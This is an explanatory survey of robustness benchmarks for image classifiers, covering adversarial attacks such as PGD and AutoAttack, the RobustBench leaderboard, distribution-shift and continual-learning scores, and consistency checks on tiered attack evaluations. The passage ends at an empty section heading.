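# Benchmarks for adversarial, out-of-distribution and sequential-learning robustness, and how they are validated

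## Three kinds of robustness and how each is scored

Robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep performing well when conditions differ from those in training. A robustness benchmark measures this ability with a fixed set of test inputs, a fixed way of changing the inputs or the training, and a score, so that researchers can compare models. Adversarial benchmarks let an adversary alter the inputs, out-of-distribution benchmarks draw the inputs from a new source, and sequential-learning benchmarks train the model on new tasks and then measure how well it still performs the old ones.

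Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. Developers fit a classifier's parameters on a training set of inputs with their correct labels by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. They choose settings such as the learning rate on a separate validation set, then measure accuracy on a test set that they used in neither step. Fitting relies on the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each parameter. Anyone with access to the model can also compute the gradient for an image's pixels, and most attacks start with that calculation. Researchers compare a new model or method with a baseline, often the same network after ordinary training.

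Test accuracy predicts later performance only if later inputs resemble the test set. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and note that an intelligent adversary breaks it. For example, a spammer who learns which words a filter blocks will misspell them. The assumption can also fail without an adversary. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, cite a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease but could not grade many images in a field study in Thailand because clinics had taken them in poor light.

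The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Grote also offer a definition that distinguishes the families. In their account, a claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies a target, which should stay stable; a modifier, which changes; a domain, which is the range of changes considered; and a tolerance, which is how much the target may acceptably move. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. For the benchmarks here, the target is accuracy, and the modifier is the individual input, the source of the inputs or the training stream.

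### When an adversary alters the input

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, typically an ordinary image with a change too small for a person to notice. The changes allowed depend on the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or a particular one, as when malware must be classified as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Capabilities determine how far the attacker may change an input.

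Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because without one a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture. An attack that exceeds the stated limits does not break the defence, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under L-infinity distortion of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. The claim would be untestable if any of these parts were missing.

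The limit on capability usually takes the form of a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts that the attacker adds to each number in the image. The two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

L-infinity measures only the largest single change. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, which combines all the changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the threat model allows, and the ε-ball is the set of all inputs within that distance of the original.

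*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every pixel at once, in whatever pattern does the most damage.

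Their L2 budget for the same images is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, and within this budget an attacker can change every value by up to about 2 levels or a single value by up to 127. Croce and colleagues took both budgets from earlier literature, which set them so that the true label should stay the same after any change within the budget.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right everywhere in the ball. For a classifier f and n test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

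$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. One bad point anywhere in the ball costs the model the whole image. With ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered images.

Nobody can compute this by trying every allowed image, because there are too many. Even counting only whole colour levels, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives up to about 10^3780 images around a single photograph. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for an allowed image that the network gets wrong. The simplest gradient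 attack changes every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard tool for its experiments. PGD takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

If the search finds a misclassified point, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the evaluator scores the image as robust, which may be wrong. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 64% against attackers without access to it and 46% against a white-box attacker who used its gradients, so its true robust accuracy is at most 46%. Certification methods prove for some images that no permitted change alters a correct answer.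 This gives a lower bound, which Croce and colleagues consider often far too low, especially for models that were not trained for certification.

A robust accuracy is close to meaningless without its norm and perturbation budget ε, and even a perfect measurement at one budget would reveal little about accuracy at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat robust accuracy as a curve over ε and show that the curves of different models can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. When they moved ε away from the usual reference value under L2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

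### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Distribution shift means that the test data come from a different source than the training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe it with domains, such as hospitals or camera traps, each of which produces its own kind of data. If $P_d$ is the distribution of data from domain d, then training and test data are two mixtures of the same ingredients:

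$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d,$$

and the shift lies in the weights q. In domain generalization the test domains have zero weight in training, as when a tumour detector learns from some hospitals and the evaluators test it on another. In subpopulation shift every test domain appears in training, but in other proportions.

The basic score is plain accuracy on the new data. For m shifted test examples $x'_j$ with labels $y'_j$,

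$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_j)=y'_j\big].$$

Out-of-distribution accuracy is defined without the clause "for every δ" that appears in robust accuracy. The evaluator runs the model once on each example and counts the correct predictions, without searching for a bad input. For subpopulation shift, Koh and colleagues usually report the score on the worst domain, because an average can hide a group on which the model fails. In their example, a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate on the Americas and 32.8% accurate on Africa, and they judge the model by the figure for Africa.

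Some test sets contain photographs taken under different circumstances, and others contain familiar photographs with artificial noise, blur or fog added. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call these natural and synthetic shifts. RobustBench ranks models on synthetic corruptions by their average accuracy over corruption types and severities. Fog may make an image look far worse than an adversarial perturbation does, but it isn't chosen to make the model fail, so the score is still an average.

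Ordinary statistics are enough to estimate that average. A model that gets 70% of 10,000 shifted images right has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. On 1,109 images, the size of one video test set that Taori and colleagues used, the margin is about 2.7. The estimate is direct, but it applies only to that source of images, so a good score on images with simulated fog is not evidence of accuracy on images from a new hospital. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

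### When the training goes on

The third kind of robustness concerns changes to the model rather than to the test inputs. *ReCoLoRA* (2026) defines sequential learning, also called continual learning, as learning from data that arrive in a sequence rather than as one fixed training set. New tasks may bring new classes, or the same classes in a new style. Training on later tasks can make the model forget earlier ones by overwriting parameters they depended on.

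Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task after each stage of training and arrange the results in an accuracy matrix. Write $R_{i,j}$ for accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks in all, the accuracy that remains on the old tasks at the end, and the loss on any one of them, are

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}R_{T,i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{forgetting}_i=R_{i,i}-R_{T,i}.$$

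The second quantity matters because low final accuracy on a task can mean either that the model forgot the task or that it never learned it well.

In one of their experiments, they made twenty tasks from images of handwritten digits, rotating the digits by a different fixed angle for each task. They trained a plain network on the tasks in sequence, with five passes over each. At the end, average accuracy over all twenty tasks was 0.43, and accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 0.40 since the network learned them. The same network reached an average accuracy of 0.89 when trained on the same data in shuffled order. With one pass per task instead of five, the average fall was only 0.08. A forgetting score thus depends on the training schedule as well as the method, so scores from different schedules are hard to compare.

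Language models learn their most valuable skills before the first task in the sequence, so *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) uses two measures. The first is how far the score on each new task drops between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. The second is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from before any of the new training to after all of it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the area, warns that a model can have a high mean score across tasks even when its performance on one of them has collapsed.

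### What a failed attack proves

For both retention and shift scores, the evaluator runs the model on fixed examples and counts how many it gets right. Adversarial scores differ because a claim of adversarial robustness is a claim that no attack works, which a single successful attack would disprove. Carlini and colleagues therefore call adversarial robustness a negative goal.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures. In an example from the same authors, a system fails once in a billion times, so a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. An adversary who looks for the failure may find it immediately, but this search can miss too. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives two explanations for an attack that finds nothing: the model is robust, or the attack is too weak.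 An attack can be weak because of poor settings or gradient masking, where some feature of the model makes its gradients useless as a guide even though adversarial examples still exist. The measured robust accuracy looks the same in all these cases.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject for a flaw in one line without showing that the theorem is false. The burden of proof lies with whoever claims robustness. This seems right, and it explains why so much of the literature on adversarial benchmarks is about the quality of attacks, a subject with no real counterpart in out-of-distribution or sequential-learning benchmarks.

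### Checking a claim and checking a suite

If a new model beats its baseline by five points on a test suite, the advantage may not be real. The attack may happen to fail on the new model, or the baseline may have been tuned less carefully. On shifted test sets, the new model may just be better on images in general, which Taori and colleagues found to be the explanation in many cases. To correct for this, they propose measuring "effective robustness", the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict. These doubts are about a particular claim, and settling them requires examining the models being compared.

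Before any new model arrives, one can check whether the suite is able to detect an advantage. The natural method is a positive control, a case with a known failure built in. Zimmermann and colleagues modify a defended classifier so that each test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then run the original attack on it. An attack that misses these examples cannot be used to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test.

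Koh and colleagues did something similar for distribution shift. They chose only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially between familiar and shifted data, which ruled out candidates such as a set of product reviews that they had split by category and by date. If standard training loses no accuracy under a shift, a better method has no loss to recover, and every model will look equally robust. For sequential learning, the plain network on the rotated digits serves the same purpose, since its fall of 0.40 shows that there is forgetting to prevent.

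The two checks can give different results. A suite may pass every control and still yield a false claim if the baseline was poor. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a defence may be sound even if its evaluation fails their test, but such an evaluation gives no reason to believe that it is.

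## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so scores are hard to compare when researchers choose their own attacks. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two of the four are improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). RobustBench is a public leaderboard whose maintainers use AutoAttack to score image classifiers.

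### Projected gradient descent

PGD searches the ε-ball for an image with a high loss, since a network is more likely to misclassify such an image. Under an L-infinity budget, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $x^t$ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The attack starts from the original image or a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value and keeps only the sign, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. It moves every value by α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value that has gone too far to the nearest allowed one, and the cycle repeats.

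Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. If the gradient's sign stays positive, the value reaches 128 in four steps. A fifth step would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the sign later flips because the rest of the image has changed, the next step lowers the value to 126. Under L2, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

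Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. This also gave them a training method, adversarial training, which chooses the parameters θ to solve

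$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

Their evidence came from networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and other defences can change the loss in ways that make PGD fail. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed many failures to two routine choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

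### A step size that adjusts itself

When PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss typically levels off after a few iterations. Running the attack for longer then adds little, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to its strength. The best step size also varies between defences.

Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's replacement, starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move. At set checkpoints, the algorithm either halves the step size or keeps it. In AutoAttack's 100-iteration runs, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time before it starts to refine.

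Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, for example, that means fewer than 17 moves. To stop the search from cycling, it also halves the step size if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image found so far.

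Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.84% under the most reliable version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing the loss as well lowered average robust accuracy to 48.53%.

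### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class i. Cross-entropy converts the logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and takes $-\log p_y$ as the loss. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

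If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision and may round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. A defence can cause this without becoming more robust. For example, multiplying all the logits by 1,000 pushes the probabilities to 0 and 1 but doesn't change any predictions.

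Croce and Hein therefore use the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR),

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{r-z_y}{a-c},$$

where r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and a and c are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, its closest rival 6 and the third class 2. The DLR is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. With every logit multiplied by 1,000 it is −4,000/8,000, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, because the constant cancels in both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classification is correct and becomes positive once a wrong class wins.

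An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit. It lacks DLR's denominator, so its size depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it produced weaker attacks than DLR on some networks, leaving robust accuracy up to 21 points higher. Its advantage over DLR never exceeded 5 points.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of DLR, which is designed to raise the score of one chosen wrong class above that of the correct class. It runs the targeted attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Targeting lowered one defence's robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

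### FAB and Square

The other two attacks search in different ways. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB to find the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD accepts any change within the budget. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class y and a rival class l by a flat surface. The estimated distance from the current image to that surface is

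$$d=\frac{|z_l-z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_y\|_q},$$

with q = 1 for an L-infinity budget and q = 2 for L2. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies both the top and the bottom by 1,000, so FAB is also immune to their scale.

At each step, the algorithm finds the points on the flat surface nearest to the current image and to the original image. It moves to a weighted average of the two, and usually slightly beyond, because the real boundary is curved. If the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues looking for a smaller change. One run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every ε. AutoAttack counts a success only when the change fits the budget. It uses a targeted version of the algorithm because the untargeted version needs more computation as the number of classes grows.

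*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced Square, a black-box attack that uses only the model's class scores, not its gradients. Under L-infinity, it begins by covering the image with random vertical stripes one pixel wide. It then repeatedly picks a random square patch and shifts each colour channel within it to the original values plus or minus ε. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. With AutoAttack's settings and a CIFAR-10 image 32 pixels wide, they start at about 29 pixels across and end at about 4 after 5,000 attempts.

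Square Attack perturbs images with stripes and squares because Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks especially sensitive to such patterns. The attack works even when gradients are useless, but gradient-based attacks usually do better when gradients are informative.

### An image must survive all four

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and still does so under all four attacks, because each attack can miss adversarial examples that another finds. The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested. Mądry's group trained one with PGD adversarial training, and the others use defences called neural level sets, bilateral adversarial training and k-winners-take-all. The perturbation limit was 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

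| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

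On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and combining all four attacks lowers accuracy almost no further. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the level-set network's accuracy because the gradients vanish, while the DLR attack halves it. Against bilateral adversarial training, the combined attacks bring accuracy more than two points below the best single attack's result, because different attacks succeed on different images. FAB finds no adversarial examples for the k-winners network, whose output jumps as the input changes, while Square lowers its accuracy much more.

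The full 2020 study covered more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For the 49 without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight of them. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. In the one exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluators had restarted PGD 180 times. Several defences reported to have record robustness were less robust than the PGD-trained network from 2018. Croce and Hein add that even researchers who tried to follow published evaluation guidelines could get the evaluation wrong.

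An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, from about 2020, lists four defences with clean accuracies of around 90% and robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%. An undefended network in the same table has a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

### Entry rules and warnings on RobustBench

AutoAttack scores are comparable only across models on which its attacks work properly. Croce and colleagues therefore admit a classifier to RobustBench only if its gradients are not generally zero, it gives the same output for the same input, and it runs no optimisation procedure while classifying. A network that rounds its inputs to a few levels can have zero gradients, which stops PGD from working. Random components make the gradients noisy and make robust accuracy ambiguous, since one image can receive different labels on different runs. An internal optimisation loop makes computing gradients very slow or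 difficult. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences with these features often obstruct the attack without making the model much more robust.

Entrants must also have a public paper, and they must supply the trained model so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers sometimes list a model temporarily based on its developers' own AutoAttack results, marked as unverified.

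The k-winners network met all the entry conditions and still got too high a score. Square lowered its robust accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient attacks did, which is suspicious because a white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well. When Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with the gradient attacks. In the 2021 version of their paper, only the k-winners network received this warning. The warning depends on Square succeeding, so it cannot flag a defence that defeats all four attacks.

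RobustBench also accepts results from outside evaluators, including results from adaptive attacks designed for a particular defence. If someone finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard shows it in a separate column as the best known value. The correction is sometimes tiny, as in 2021, when the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.56% after its developers added another attack. Croce and colleagues have said they would replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently beat it using a similar amount of computation.

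### The case for a standard attack

Adaptive attacks can exploit weaknesses that no general attack anticipates, but Croce and colleagues object to basing a leaderboard on them because they take a long time to design and can't be standardised. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to test the defences it listed, and they did so too rarely to keep it current. Adaptive evaluations are also not always reliable. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose developers had already attempted such evaluations.

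A standard attack tests every model in the same way and gives repeatable results. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points. Testing one of the CIFAR-10 models took 11.8 hours on a single GPU, which is practical for a laboratory evaluating a new defence.

Repeatable results can still be wrong. AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy may be close to the true value for one model and far above it for another, so part of the gap between two entries may come from the attack. Developers also know the four attacks in advance and can adapt a defence to them, either deliberately or by keeping whichever variant scores best. RobustBench's maintainers welcome outside attacks partly for this reason. They also concede that their entry rules could discourage research on the defences those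 rules exclude.

Using AutoAttack to rank many similar models seems sensible, because designing a custom attack for each would be impractical. An AutoAttack result is much weaker evidence about a single unusual defence. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary networks, which it calls vanilla models, with all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed. Those 186 models were on four tracks, each with its own dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

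| Track | Models | Best entry, clean | Best entry, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On all four tracks, the entry with the highest robust accuracy uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The best CIFAR-10 result under L-infinity has risen by more than nine points from the 65.87% recorded in a copy of the leaderboard from about 2020. Each ranking holds for only one budget, and Scionis and colleagues found that the models can rank differently under other budgets.

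The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to Bunzel, but researchers still use both RobustBench and AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 17 robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench to study how robust networks categorise images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports AutoAttack results alongside those of older attacks and describes AutoAttack as the evaluation that many consider most reliable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which presents a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, FAB and Square found no adversarial examples that Auto-PGD had missed. The 2020 tests of a PGD-trained network gave much the same result. On networks trained with conventional adversarial training, Auto-PGD finds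 nearly all the adversarial examples, and the other two attacks serve mainly as a check for gradient masking.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but omit the clean accuracy the same network would have had without adversarial training. Bunzel subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of the robust model. A negative result means the robust model makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

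The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference model. The average robust CIFAR-10 model on the L-infinity track is 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier, but some of that difference comes from the ordinary model's better architecture. Bunzel therefore also matched 184 of the 186 models with an ordinary network of the same or similar design. Of these matches, 94 are proxies, which he used where he had no published accuracy for the exact architecture. For example, he used WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16, a larger network common among the robust models. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets.

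| Track | All architecture matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | −7.59 (96) | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | −3.50 (20) | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | −17.47 (38) | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | −8.52 (30) | −8.52 (30) |

These numbers come from the tables in *VanillaBench*, which are more reliable than some of its figure captions. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

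Proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, removing them narrows the gap by 3.5 points, but only ten models remain, and they may differ from the other 28 in ways other than match quality. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because every match there is exact.

Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published papers and model collections, whose training recipes differ from those of the robust models. For ImageNet he mostly used networks trained with their original recipes. Improved recipes exist, so the gap to a well-trained ordinary network is probably wider than 8.52 points. About a quarter of the robust models on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity track also had extra training data, which tends to raise clean accuracy and may hide some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

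## Arranging adversarial tests in tiers

A robust accuracy score on RobustBench comes from one set of attacks at one perturbation budget. A tiered suite tests the same model against a series of attackers, from weak to strong, so the results show where the model starts to fail. They also help check the attacks, because some combinations of scores are impossible if every attack works properly. The tests can vary along four axes.

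| Axis | Tests, weakest first | Expected effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Random noise, transferred examples, black-box queries, fixed white-box attacks, adaptive attacks | Falls or stays level |
| Computation | 100 iterations, then 200, 400 and so on | Falls, then levels off |
| Perturbation size | ε from 0 up to complete replacement of the image | Falls to zero |
| Perturbation type | L-infinity, L2, shifted pixels, changed colours | No fixed order between types, but lowest against all of them combined |

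*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) was an early suite of this kind. It compared eight CIFAR-10 models under white-box attacks, transferred examples and two kinds of black-box attack, using the same attack settings for every model.

### What the attacker knows

The weakest attack adds random noise within the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 noise samples per image. If noise alone causes errors, harmful perturbations must be common, and any competent search should find them. A model that makes no errors under noise may still be very fragile, since random trials can miss rare failures.

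Transferred examples come from an attack on a different network, called a substitute. An image that fools one network tends to fool others, even those with a different architecture and training data. The attacker never uses the target's gradients, so a defence that merely spoils those gradients gives no protection. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute may have been too different from the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as close to the target as possible, such as the same network without its defence. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used an adversarially trained network as the substitute, because examples made on weaker networks rarely fooled the robust ones.

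An attacker with query access can submit images to the target model and learn from the outputs. Score-based attacks such as Square use the score for every class, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. Decision-based attacks need many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident. A model that withstands 10,000 queries may be safe if a web service cuts attackers off at that number, but not if they can send more. Random components in a model interfere with both kinds of attack.

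Fixed white-box attacks, including most of AutoAttack, use the target's gradients with settings chosen in advance. Their designers tuned those settings on earlier defences, so the attacks may work badly on a new one. An adaptive attacker has the same access but puts in more effort, first studying the defence to see why existing attacks might fail and then changing the attack to suit.

Carlini and colleagues think an evaluation without adaptive attacks is of very limited use. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a secret, such as a random key, only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Adaptive attacks are therefore the only tier that directly tests a claim of white-box robustness, though a good score on that tier still covers only the attacks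 that someone devised.

### The order that results must obey

Suppose attacker B can do everything that attacker A can do, and perhaps more. B can always copy A's attack, so the model's true robust accuracy satisfies

$$\mathrm{RA}_B(\varepsilon)\le \mathrm{RA}_A(\varepsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{RA}_A(\varepsilon')\le \mathrm{RA}_A(\varepsilon)\ \text{ for } \varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon .$$

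Giving the attacker more knowledge, more queries or a larger budget can never help the model. The order between transfer attacks and query attacks is less strict, because building a good substitute model may require training data that an attacker with only query access lacks.

These inequalities hold for the best possible attack in each tier. Measured scores can violate them, which means that the attack in the stronger tier missed some adversarial examples. Suppose an evaluator attacks a model on 1,000 images at ε = 8/255, and accuracy is 52% under a black-box attack but 61% under a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack, which needs only the model's outputs, so accuracy against white-box attackers is at most 52%, and the 61% figure is at least nine points too high.

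The white-box result is still untrustworthy, even with the figure lowered to 52%. The white-box attack missed at least 90 adversarial examples that a less informed attack found, so its failure on the remaining images is poor evidence that none exist there. Gradient masking or bad attack settings could explain the misses, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 52%.

Comparing the attacks image by image gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy. Suppose that of 1,000 images, 470 survive both attacks, 140 fall only to the black-box attack and 50 fall only to the white-box attack. The evaluator can then claim at most 47% robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues expect a gradient-free attack to succeed where a gradient-based one fails on very few images, but here it does so on 140. If the two attacks' scores were swapped, they would be consistent, but both attacks could still be weak.

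An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should defeat every model. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey image. The classifier gives that image a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. With a budget of 1, the attacker can substitute any image, and accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. An attack that still leaves 40% accuracy at this budget is not working properly.

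*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), which proposes a defence, reports each of these checks. Iterative attacks are stronger than a single-step attack, white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones, gradient-based attacks are stronger than gradient-free ones, and the success rate rises with the budget until it reaches 100%. Such results rule out some common mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check on their list.

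### Computation and query limits

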